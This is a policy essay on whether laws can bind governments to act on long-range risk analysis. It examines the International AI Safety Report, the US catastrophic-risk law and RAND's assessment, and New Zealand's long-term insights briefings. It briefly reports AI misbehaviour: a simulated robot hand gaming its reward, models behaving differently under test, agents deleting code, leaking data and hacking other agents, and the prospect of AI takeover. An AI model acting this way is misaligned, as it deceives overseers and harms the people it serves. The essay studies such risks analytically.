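# How governments can be bound to act on long-range AI risk analysis

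## What it takes for risk analysis to bind a government

Long-range risk analysis systematically estimates the likelihood and severity of harms that may arise years or decades ahead. Governments often commission it, on pandemics, climate change, pension shortfalls and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), but they are usually free to ignore it. Analysis binds a government only when ignoring it breaches a legal duty, triggers a default outcome or has some other adverse consequence. Legislatures have tried many ways of creating such consequences, including statutory deadlines for reports, duties on ministers, independent advisers and expiry dates on laws. A few have begun to do the same for AI.

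### An analysis that binds nobody

The best-known analysis of AI risk, the *International AI Safety Report*, carries no such consequence. Governments asked for this shared scientific account of advanced AI at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and its second edition appeared in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed, and the British government's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

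Nominating a panel member is a weak form of government support. Panel members gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer separates the text from the views of the governments that supported it. The writers made no policy recommendations, and no government has to respond to the findings, debate them or fund anything because of them.

The United States, where developers built most of the notable AI models of 2024, is not on the list of nominating countries. Bengio confirmed at the time of publication that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The refusal fits the administration's earlier position. Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025), and the United States declined to sign that summit's nonbinding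 declaration, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025), by the think tank CSIS. The United States has not refused all talks. The AI safety newsletter *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a new dialogue on AI between the United States and China that September.

Even a willing government would struggle to keep up with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In early 2026 they judged that AI agents, meaning systems that act with limited human oversight, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Later models far exceed that figure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may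 entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI similarly warned in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Five links from analysis to decision

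In an older case, President Jimmy Carter ordered a study in May 1977 of the major issues the world would face over the coming decades. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* came out in July 1980, and the Reagan administration, which took office six months later, largely ignored it. The trouble was that nobody had to act on the report, not that it was poor work. *Governing for the Future*, a paper by the New Zealand policy scholar Jonathan Boston (2014), calls it substantial and impressive.

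The path from an analysis to an act of government has five links:

1. Production. Someone produces the analysis, on a schedule and with enough money and independence to make it worth reading.
2. Delivery. The analysis reaches a body with power over law or money, such as a cabinet, a legislature or a budget committee.
3. Response. That body must respond, in public and by a date.
4. Decision. A decision or a budget follows.
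5. Enforcement. Someone outside the government of the day, such as a court, an auditor or a legislature, can act when the government skips a step.

Global 2000 had production and delivery. The *International AI Safety Report* has very good production, but its delivery rests on courtesy, such as the forewords supplied by ministers from Britain and India. It has none of the later stages needed to bind a government.

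Lawmakers use a few legal forms to connect risk analysis to government action. A procedural duty requires a government to follow steps, such as assessing or consulting, but leaves the decision itself free. For example, a US federal agency must study a dam's environmental effects before approving it, but may still approve it if the study finds harm. A substantive duty requires a government to reach a stated result, as British law requires ministers to bring the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. A duty to respond requires a government to answer advice publicly, usually by accepting it or giving reasons for refusing, and British ministers must answer their climate advisers this way every year. A default outcome takes effect when nobody acts. For example, many Texas state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

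These forms differ in who must act to get a result. Where the law imposes only a duty, people who want action must notice that the government has failed and then put pressure on it. A default takes effect unless its opponents win a majority to change it. Courts can also enforce some forms more easily than others. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and a judge can readily tell whether an agency carried out an assessment. A promise about 2050 is harder to litigate in 2030, because the government has not yet missed the deadline.

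### Why governments discount the future

A cabinet could accept every finding in a risk analysis and still do nothing. In *Governing for the Long Term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) identified three hurdles to policies that require society to make sacrifices now for later benefits. The first is electoral risk, which arises because voters' attention is limited. The second is prediction, because long-term effects are too complex for anyone to be sure the sacrifice will be worthwhile. The third is institutional capacity, because interest groups would rather win a larger share of today's resources than give up something now for later gains.

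Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, compared pension reform in Britain and the United States. Pensions are a good test because the problem arrives slowly and the arithmetic is public. Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform, which most scholars had treated as the radical one because it cut future pensions deeply, put off most of the pain. Its cuts to the earnings-related scheme would reach full force only in 2010. American politicians imposed costs at once. Their 1977 law contained the largest peacetime tax increase the country had seen, worth more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year in the first four years, and planners expected it to hold both benefits and contribution rates steady until 2029. Another law in 1983 raised taxes and trimmed benefits again.

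The usual theories do not easily explain this result. Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority in one of the most centralised democracies, while authority over the American programme was divided between two houses of Congress and the presidency. Those who would pay had far more chances to block the American reforms than the British one. Jacobs's explanation is that organised interests, which look much further ahead than the average voter, see the long-term problem coming and first try to push its cost onto someone else. They accept an investment when institutions prevent that. If that is right, a law can make a government more far-sighted by closing off the cheaper alternatives, even if the people in it are no wiser.

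The role of elections in short-term policymaking is less settled than most people in government assume. None of the 100 or more people Boston had interviewed or consulted by 2014 seriously questioned that democracies lean toward the short term. Yet *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review that draws on 57 studies, found mixed evidence that a coming election makes politicians less willing to pursue long-term policy. Across 125 countries, ruling parties produced fewer new environmental laws in the year before a legislative election, but members of the US House of Representatives became more likely to vote for environmental bills as an election approached. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024) asked more than 1,500 elected politicians, over several years, to choose between short-term and long-term solutions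 to a local problem. They found no sign that closeness to an election affected the answers. Politicians' beliefs about whether voters look to the short or the long term strongly predicted their choices. The survey involved no real votes, so it cannot settle the matter, but it weakens the idea that longer terms of office would solve the problem.

Voters may also be less impatient than they look. Some of the scholars Ogami reviews, including Boston, argue that people resist long-term policies mainly because they doubt that a government will or can keep its promise. A voter who expects the next cabinet to spend the savings has no reason to accept the cost. Commitment devices are meant to deal with this lack of credibility.

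### Commitment devices

A commitment device limits a decision-maker's later freedom or penalizes its use. Boston gives the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without wrecking his ship, so he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and disregard any order to release him. Political commitment devices range from constitutional provisions, which are deliberately hard to change, to election promises, where the only penalty for breaking them is embarrassment. Statutory targets, trust funds, agreements among several parties and institutions with long-term missions fall between these.

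Odysseus had a crew to keep him tied to the mast, but governments "always retain the power to unbind themselves", as Boston puts it. Australia's government, for example, abolished the country's carbon tax in 2014. Bodies that exist only to give long-range advice are even easier to remove. Britain's Central Policy Review Staff lasted from 1970 to 1983, and Australia's Priorities Review Staff from 1973 to 1976. A commitment device can do little more than make it slow, public and expensive to reverse a decision. Still, a modest expectation that a policy will last seems to matter. In a Swedish study that Ogami cites, local politicians who saw little risk of reversal were less likely to feel that they would lose votes by investing for the long term.

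### The case for leaving governments free

Elections exist so that voters can change course, and a government that ties its successors' hands uses authority that later voters never gave it. The disagreements are often about values, such as how to weigh the interests of people not yet born against those of people now poor, and no risk analysis can settle those. Boston, who favours commitment devices, accepts much of this. Some proposals for protecting the future, such as giving extra weight to younger people's votes or taking the vote away from the old, strike Boston as questionable and in some cases anti-democratic. Boston also tentatively sides with critics of a constitutional balanced-budget rule.

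Even careful forecasts can be wrong. When Congress passed the 1983 pension law, official projections showed the system staying solvent until 2060. By 2014, its main trust fund was projected to run out around 2033. The two projections do not cover exactly the same funds, but they differ by 27 years, and pensions are about as easy to model as anything long-range. A law that tied policy to the 1983 projection would have committed the government to a mistaken forecast.

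This objection applies most strongly to substantive duties and automatic outcomes. It hardly applies to a duty to respond, since a government that distrusts a forecast only has to explain why. But a government can also meet that duty by publishing a poor reason. Scheduled reviews are a compromise. They let a legislature correct an old forecast, but they also give a hostile majority a regular opportunity to abolish the whole arrangement.

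### Capture, and evidence that a mechanism works

Capture means steering a public body or process away from its stated purpose to serve a private or partisan interest. A draft finding that changed after an affected company complained would be evidence of capture, as would a run of appointments from one party or industry followed by a shift in the body's conclusions. Other evidence would be a budget cut soon after unwelcome findings, or a persistent gap between the body's judgements and those of similar bodies that the same interest cannot reach. A disappointing conclusion does not prove capture by itself. A legislature that votes in public to end an institution has not captured it, even if it acted under heavy lobbying.

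Voting records can also show signs of industry influence. According to a study in Ogami's review, members of the US House with large contributions from the oil and gas industry were more likely to vote against environmental bills in ordinary times and more likely to vote for them just before an election. This shift with public attention suggests influence, though it does not rule out that the industry gave money to candidates who already agreed with it. It also suggests that publicity offers some protection, which is an argument for making governments respond to advice publicly.

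It is harder to establish whether a mechanism works than whether someone has captured it. Reports, hearings and punctual replies are easy to count, but identifying a changed decision requires guessing what the government would have done otherwise, and a disaster that never happens leaves no record of who prevented it. Countries that pass far-sighted laws may also have been more far-sighted to begin with. Boston, who had collected well over 60 proposals for improving long-term government, notes that a reform may succeed in one political setting and fail in another, and that its effects may become clear only long afterwards. The most convincing evidence is therefore a changed budget line or legal provision, along with documents tracing the change to the analysis. Mentions in parliamentary debate show only that someone read the analysis, and a count of published reports shows only how many were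 produced.

### What is different about AI

A trigger is a rule under which a stated finding or forecast automatically starts a legal or budgetary step. Legislatures can base one on tonnes of carbon dioxide in climate policy, or on the date a fund will run out of money in pension policy, but AI has no agreed unit of risk. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that test results are a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one study they cite, models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. Some models can also tell a test from real use.

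Some current rules set their requirements by the computing power used to train a model, which has been the nearest thing to a usable number. Developers have since found ways to improve performance by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which may let a system become more capable without reaching the legal threshold. A legislature could instead leave the judgement to an expert body, which can revise its criteria as the technology changes. But that brings back discretion, and anyone who wants to influence the outcome can try to influence the body.

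Companies also hold much of the evidence. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal evaluations, and much of this never becomes public. The leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they sell. Outsiders can hardly build their own to check, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Producing the analysis, the link that is easiest to secure for pensions or climate, thus depends for AI on the cooperation of the firms under study. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 report. The writers kept full control of the text, and asking the companies is a sensible way to get facts right, but it is also how capture would most easily happen. China, the European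 Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which could give governments evidence of their own. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered these measures too recent for anyone to know how useful they would be.

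## The US law that requires a report on global catastrophic risk

In December 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the executive branch to estimate the risk of human extinction. It was a small part of that year's defence authorisation act, a yearly bill that sets military policy and often carries unrelated measures. The Risk Management Act relies on a mandated report, meaning one that a law requires a public body to produce by a set date.

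### What the Act requires

The Act's definitions and main duties are in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation across the world. The homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of these risks. They must involve senior officials from a list with sixteen named entries, including the national security adviser, the Treasury, NASA and the Commerce Department's standards agency.

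The secretary had to send the first report to Congress by 23 December 2023 and owes another every ten years. Each report must include:

- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates for each where these are feasible and credible
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
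- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
- an explanation of what limits the secretary's ability to assess the risk
- recommendations for legislation, where appropriate.

The recommendations only have to support the evaluation and assessment of risk, so a secretary could comply in full without proposing anything that would make a catastrophe less likely. The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, supervolcanoes and, last, the accidental or intentional dangers of "emerging technologies", but it does not mention AI by name.

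The law also requires the secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal agencies work together in emergencies. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophe in the United States. Planners must assume, for example, that the disaster has left state and local governments largely inoperable and that the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to help much.

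The annex has no deadline, so the department may put it off indefinitely. According to the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex being added, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline takes effect until the department adds the annex. The Act also doesn't require the annex to draw on the assessment, so the department could write either one without the other.

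### What Congress took out

The law came from a bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced in June with Gary Peters, a Democrat, and two colleagues. The bill was considerably stronger than the law. It would have required the president, rather than a cabinet secretary, to give Congress the assessment, and to set up an interagency committee within 90 days to support it. Within 180 days of the assessment, the president would also have had to report on whether the government's plans for keeping itself running could withstand the risks it described, and include a budget proposal.

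Only the budget proposal in the bill would have linked a finding about risk to a sum of money. The final Act omits it, along with the committee, the whole continuity report, and a review of whether intelligence and early-warning systems could detect these threats. The Act also drops the director of national intelligence from the list of officials to involve. The bill as introduced gave the president one year to write the civilian strategy, which became the annex with no deadline.

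The Senate committee that reviewed the original bill strengthened it in one way, by requiring an assessment every ten years instead of only one. It is not clear who wanted the cuts, or why. The cuts weakened the law, but they are not evidence of capture because they happened while Congress was still drafting it.

### The RAND assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the research organisation RAND runs for the department under contract. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* announced the resulting report as new on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

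*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified literature on six hazards, found through keyword searches of research databases. For each hazard, it examines how a catastrophe could happen, how good the evidence is, how the risk might change in the next decade and what could reduce it. Besides deaths, it counts damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities as possible catastrophes.

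| Hazard | Likelihood, as RAND summarised it | Direction over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Steady or falling |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact causing global devastation in about 10 million years | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent | Rising |
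| Severe pandemics | No overall figure | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain, with no figure | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues left that item out of their list of tasks. They explained that they did not focus on probabilities because the evidence for several of the hazards is sparse, and they would have had little confidence in any number, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also argued that adding up such different risks would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe the chain of events behind each hazard, which helps officials see where they could intervene.

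The table gives some support to this argument. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 per cent, based on an annual chance of one in 15,000, and the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid is about three in a million. Any plausible figure for nuclear war would be far larger than both, and the published figures differ in almost every respect, so a total given to Congress would mostly have reflected which nuclear estimate the analysts picked. Still, the Act lets the department skip an estimate for an individual threat if it is not "feasible and credible", but makes no such exception for the combined estimate. Without numbers, a law also cannot use a risk level as a trigger, for example by starting a budget process when a risk passes 1 per cent.

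The assessment also covers fewer hazards than the Act requires. Willis and colleagues wrote that Congress had "narrowly identified" the six they covered, but the statute gives these as examples, and the report is supposed to list every potential catastrophic threat, however improbable. The department had asked RAND to focus on those six, and in that request it replaced "emerging technologies" with AI.

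### What the assessment found on AI

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, comparing it to "pouring gas on a fire". Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical force of its own and causes a catastrophe only through the people and systems that use it. It might help someone make a weapon. It might also pursue a badly specified goal, fail in unfamiliar conditions or be compromised by an attacker who tampers with its data, and its mistakes can be hard to find and fix.

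The assessment uses a 2017 experiment to show how a badly specified goal goes wrong. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball, and a human judged its success from a camera image. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing and earned the reward. The assessment applies the same reasoning to larger cases, such as a warning system that wrongly tells a nation's leader that nuclear missiles are on their way.

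Willis and colleagues were dismissive of the possibility that AI systems could escape human control and take power. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. Their support for the 30-year judgement is thin. They cited one work on AI consciousness and another on whether language models' abilities appear suddenly, and neither is a forecast of AI takeover. Later they reported a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity, such as extinction. They took the surveys they reported as a sign that more research was needed.

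Their advice on planning is hard to apply to AI. They recommended that governments develop plans and strategies when an assessment has adequate evidence, but they rated the evidence on AI as very weak. Their summary of ways to reduce each risk lists response to and recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. The annex is entirely about response and recovery, so an official writing it would find nothing about AI to include. They did recommend more federally funded research and planning methods that can handle uncertainty.

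Others think that not knowing when dangerous systems will arrive strengthens the case for early planning. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, records broad agreement on this at a forum the group held in the US Capitol in September 2025. The forum had about 80 participants, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was its partner and funder. Participants favoured exercises and contingency plans that would be useful whatever happens. Such preparation costs little compared with the harms in question, and the planners learn something even if the forecast is wrong. A stronger objection than cost is that a plan for an undefined event may give officials false confidence.

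### What followed

RAND's work may not be the report that Congress required. Willis and colleagues wrote that their analysis would help inform FEMA's response to the Act and did not necessarily reflect the department's official position. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), an article on an American Enterprise Institute site, credited the department with publishing the first assessment under the Act. It is unconfirmed whether the secretary formally sent that document, or any other, to the committees due to receive the report.

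It is equally unclear what happened to the annexes. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) came out three months after the Act passed. It lists five incident annexes, on food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. None covers the general catastrophe that the Act describes. FEMA had very little time to add one, though, and it planned to review the document only every four years, which suggests the next review would be in 2027.

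A limited search of public sources found no later annex, test exercise, hearing on the assessment, money appropriated because of it or recommendation that became law. This is weak evidence that none exists, because FEMA's plan allows for classified annexes and a budget line may fund preparedness without naming the Act. But the general picture for AI is consistent with little having happened. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists judged that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future AI systems that create systemic risks. Its options included a government-wide hub to coordinate work on advanced AI risk, which would resemble the interagency committee that Congress dropped in 2022 but cover only one hazard.

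FEMA shares responsibility for carrying out the law, but in January 2025 President Trump called for the dissolution of the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The duties in the catastrophic risk law remain in force, but an agency threatened with dissolution has little reason to put effort into an annex that has no deadline.

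### Where the chain breaks

The Act does fairly well at ensuring that the analysis is produced, which is one of the five links between analysis and decision. It requires the work, names who must do it and specifies what it must contain. The department produced a substantial report, but it was late and had gaps.

The Act names four committees to receive the report: the Senate committees on homeland security and on armed services, and the House committees on transportation and on armed services. Delivery is weaker than it looks because the list omits the appropriations committees, which decide annual spending, and the committees that usually handle technology policy.

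The Act does not require anyone to respond to the report. No committee has to hold a hearing, and neither the president nor Congress has to accept the findings or explain rejecting them. The annex comes closest to a decision, but it covers only how to cope with a catastrophe, and the department may write it without reading the assessment.

The duty is hard to enforce from outside the department. The Act sets no penalty for a late or incomplete report, and American courts have been reluctant to step in. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), a federal appeals court declined to judge whether a report that the interior secretary owed to Congress was good enough, reasoning that Congress could deal with the matter itself. That leaves the congressional committees, which can summon the secretary or withhold money if enough of their members care.

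### Reports to Congress in general

The Act added to the many reports that agencies already owed Congress. The clerk of the House of Representatives keeps a list of these reports, which has thousands of entries, and the *Washington Post* reported in 2014 that Congress was expecting more than 4,000 that year. No committee could read that many closely. Good figures on how many arrive late or go unread are hard to find, partly because for most of this period nobody collected the reports in one public place.

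Congress tried to reduce the number of recurring reports with the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995, which ended many of them after four years unless a law specifically saved them. Making reports expire can clear away useless paperwork, but it can also end a useful report by accident. The Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy lapsed this way in 2000. Congress restored it within the year and required the chair to appear at hearings on it.

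The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, passed in 2022 as part of the same defence act as the law on catastrophic risk, requires the Government Publishing Office to put the reports that Congress requires on a public website. Journalists, researchers and opposition politicians can then use a report that its official recipients ignore, but publication does not oblige anyone to act.

A report can be worth having even if nobody acts on it at once. To write one, an agency must find people who understand the subject and have them put their conclusions on paper. Later legislators then have definitions, evidence and a list of open questions when an event makes the subject urgent. The catastrophic-risk assessment is a fairly good example. It put six very different hazards in a common format and identified where the evidence was poor, so any future committee that wants to regulate one of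 them can start there. The Federal Reserve's chair also has to defend its report in person before legislators twice a year. The Act on catastrophic risk could have required a similar hearing at almost no cost.

The defence works best when knowledge lasts. An account of supervolcanoes from 2024 will still be useful in 2034.

### A ten-year report on a fast-changing technology

Counting from the first deadline, the next assessment is due in December 2033, but the AI chapter is already out of date. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described existing AI as narrow, with each system producing output relevant to a single kind of mental task. The *International AI Safety Report* recorded that by early 2026 AI agents were completing some programming tasks with little human oversight. Newer models do far more.

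The assessment hardly discussed AI agents, but RAND's own work was covering their risks less than two years later. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of business and national life. Jackson cited news reports of AI agents that had deleted companies' code, leaked sensitive information and hacked other agents. In a survey that Jackson quoted, almost a quarter of companies already using AI had adopted agents to at least a moderate degree, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

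The Act also does not cover most of the incidents Jackson expects. Each would cost millions to billions of dollars, far short of a national or global catastrophe, but together they could cancel out much of the benefit of AI. Because the Act is concerned with harm on the scale of civilisation, a secretary could follow it exactly without mentioning them.

Congress could require more frequent reports on AI and keep the ten-year cycle for other hazards, such as volcanoes. New Zealand requires its government departments to publish long-term briefings at least every three years. Even three years is a long time in AI, and a yearly update on AI alone would cost much less than repeating the whole assessment. But the committees could ignore the extra reports too, so the change would do little without a hearing or a required reply.

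Access to evidence is harder to fix. RAND relied on published, unclassified research, which is reasonable for asteroids because astronomers publish their findings, but AI companies keep many of their test results private. Several AI bills in Congress would place reporting duties on developers. The 2022 Act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, so the secretary can request a company's internal test results but cannot use the Act to demand them.

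## New Zealand's long-term insights briefings

The American law on catastrophic risk requires one cabinet secretary to report every ten years. New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 instead required the head of each government department, known as a chief executive, to publish a "long-term insights briefing" at least once every three years. Departments had finished one round and were partway through a second when Parliament changed the law. Since June 2026, only the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) has had to write one.

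### How the 2020 law protected the analysis

The original clause appears in the *LTIB Survey* (2021) by the McGuinness Institute, a Wellington think tank that follows the briefings. The clause required each chief executive to give the briefing to the responsible minister but to act "independently of Ministers". The briefings were meant to give the public information about medium- and long-term trends, risks and opportunities, along with impartial analysis and policy options.

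Independence mattered because chief executives otherwise answer to ministers, who may not welcome a gloomy forecast for their portfolios. Under the Act, the chief executive chose the subject and did not need the minister's approval for the text. Ministers still had some warning, because DPMC told departments in *Long-term Insights Briefings overview of steps* (2024) to inform the minister of a proposed topic under a "no surprises" principle.

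A briefing could describe the strengths and weaknesses of policy options but could not favour one, and ministers did not have to respond. Menzies, Jackson and Boston (2024), in the main academic review of the briefings, explain that the ban on recommendations was meant to minimise tension between chief executives and ministers, and that the lack of a duty to respond also reduced the potential for conflict. The drawback was that officials could write freely partly because ministers could ignore them.

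Parliament was supposed to make up for that. The minister had to formally present each briefing to the House, and a select committee, a small group of MPs covering one subject area, then examined it. The McGuinness Institute's *Think Piece 36* (2021) called this a "game-changer" because opposition parties, which rarely see officials' analysis, could use the briefings in their own policies. A future government might therefore act on a briefing that the current one disliked.

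Departments also had to consult the public twice, on the subject and on the draft, and take the feedback into account. Outsiders could object if a department avoided an important subject, and anyone could compare the draft with the final version. The three-year cycle matched the parliamentary term. Parliament's Standing Orders Committee wanted the first briefings by June 2022, early enough for committees to study them and for parties to use them in their manifestos for the October 2023 election. The government gave departments no extra money for the work.

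### What the first round produced

DPMC's *System-wide review of the process for the first round* (2023) counted 19 briefings, four of them written jointly by several agencies. Subjects included imprisonment up to 2050, housing for an ageing population, automated vehicles and business uses of blockchain. The briefings looked 10 to 40 years ahead. Some consultations drew 2,800 responses and others fewer than 30. Only a minority of the briefings analysed policy options and their pros and cons, although the Act named options as part of their purpose.

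Most of the briefings were late. Nine did not arrive until 2023, which left committees little time before the election. The COVID-19 pandemic and Cyclone Gabrielle contributed to the delays.

Menzies and colleagues had reason to want the briefings to succeed, since Boston took part in the consultations that led to the legal requirement and all three advised departments on their work, but their assessment was harsh. By their criteria, about half the briefings dealt with a critical long-term issue. The Ministry for Primary Industries, for example, wrote about changing tastes in food, although climate change and biodiversity loss might matter more to the country's farmers. Fourteen briefings used some recognised foresight technique, but only four developed scenarios.

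The reviewers also found that most briefings "played safe and avoided politically sensitive topics", which they attributed to chief executives needing to work well with their ministers. The Treasury was an exception and raised the option of a capital gains tax, which is highly contentious in New Zealand. The law stopped ministers from vetoing topics, but it gave chief executives no reason to choose difficult ones. Officials who expect to work with the same minister for years may censor themselves without being told to.

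Select committees had reviewed 17 briefings by the time Parliament dissolved in August 2023. Menzies and colleagues judged most of these reviews cursory. They found no committee that had sought independent advice on a briefing's contents, and most of the few recommendations were bland, such as asking the House to take note of the report. The committee reports were on the House's agenda in mid-2023, but MPs did not debate them before the election. According to DPMC, committees already had heavy workloads and found the 90-day reporting deadline too short. New Zealand gave the work to ordinary subject committees rather than a specialist body like Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future.

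Neither review traced a law or a budget decision to a briefing. Menzies and colleagues thought it too early to judge the long-term effect, but they found little media coverage, little evidence that political parties had used the briefings, and "minimal impact" on public debate or policy. DPMC reported that the briefings had influenced departments' own work programmes and strategic plans, but it had reviewed how departments wrote them, not their quality or effect on policy. Inland Revenue told its select committee that the exercise had been extremely useful. The minister's papers later showed that many chief executives were less enthusiastic in private.

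### Where AI appeared

Departments gave AI very little attention. The Public Service Commission's *Published briefings* (2026), a list dated March 2026, has 31 titles from the two rounds, and none mentions AI. The list may be incomplete, since McGuinness (2026) noted in *OIA 2026/14* that it lacked a recent Inland Revenue briefing, but that briefing was about the tax system.

The subject closest to AI in the first round was automated vehicles. The Ministry of Transport's briefing on them provoked a dispute in committee, where opposition MPs accused the ministry of taking "an ideological view around car use". Menzies and colleagues thought a related complaint might have some merit, that the ministry had concentrated on one technology instead of the future of the transport system. Of the first 19 briefings, they counted only three that treated digital technology as a driver of change, compared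 with 14 for demographics and eight for climate change.

That was understandable in 2021 and 2022, when departments were choosing their first subjects before ChatGPT's release. It is harder to excuse in the second round, because DPMC's timetable had departments choosing topics in mid-2024. In February 2026 the Department of Corrections published a briefing on how new technology could make prisons more efficient and effective, and the Ministry of Defence published one on how innovation might affect the country's military capabilities after 2035. Judging by the titles, both departments were mainly interested in what technology could do for their own work. Departments naturally do this when they pick their own subjects, so risks that belong to no single department go unexamined.

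Australia covered AI in its briefings sooner than New Zealand did. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a trial briefing in late 2023 on how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services. According to Menzies and colleagues, Australia had deliberately decided against a briefing from every department and instead planned a few each year, which departments would write together under central leadership with dedicated staff.

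### From 34 briefings to one

New Zealand's coalition government, elected in 2023, also wanted fewer briefings. In a Cabinet paper included in the Public Service Commission's *Amendments to Public Service Act 2020* (2025), Judith Collins, the minister for the public service, argued that the Act prescribed the process in too much detail, that the briefings overlapped, and that long-term thinking should be a core part of departments' work instead of a separate task every three years. She said a single briefing in each term of government would be better focused and coordinated.

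Saving money was another reason. The Public Service Commission's *Draft papers and advice* (2025) records the minister's view that duplication had wasted money, and reports that chief executives agreed. Some chief executives doubted that every agency needed to write a briefing, because some agencies had no policy role and others dealt with secret material.

The same officials defended the briefings, telling the minister that the requirement made agencies think about the long term and countered "the tendency toward short-termism". They warned that central agencies lack specialised knowledge of every field and that most departments would no longer have to do this kind of thinking. At that stage they proposed a joint report by the heads of the Commission, the Treasury, DPMC and other agencies, who could request analysis from the rest. The final law leaves the job to DPMC alone and does not require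 other departments to contribute.

New Zealand often requires officials to analyse a proposal's likely effects before Cabinet decides. The Ministry for Regulation exempted the briefing proposal from this step on the ground that changes to the government's internal arrangements would have, at most, minor economic, social or environmental effects, according to the Public Service Commission's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025). That reason is weak here, because the briefings existed to inform people outside the government. Because of the exemption, nobody had to estimate the savings or compare one briefing with, for example, six. The Commission acknowledged that the 2020 Act had not yet had a comprehensive review and that departments had mixed views on the change.

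Parliament's Governance and Administration Committee, in its report on the *Public Service Amendment Bill*, said that 68 of the 94 written submissions it received opposed the bill, 5 supported it, 7 supported it in part and 14 took no stated position. These totals do not measure views on the briefings alone, because the bill also removed duties on diversity and pay equity. RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025) reported that most submissions focused on the diversity changes, but the committee listed the loss of long-term focus among submitters' main concerns.

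The most specific objection came from David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, who advises MPs on procedure. Wilson told MPs that almost every committee had been receiving a briefing in its own field, and that most would now have none to examine. Wilson accepted that the system needed better coordination, and proposed that DPMC coordinate the briefings while departments kept writing them.

The Taxpayers' Union's *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* similarly proposed that departments write briefings by sector, with DPMC coordinating them. The group campaigns against wasteful public spending, so it had reason to welcome the savings from full centralisation, but it opposed the idea, arguing that it would dilute expertise and weaken transparency.

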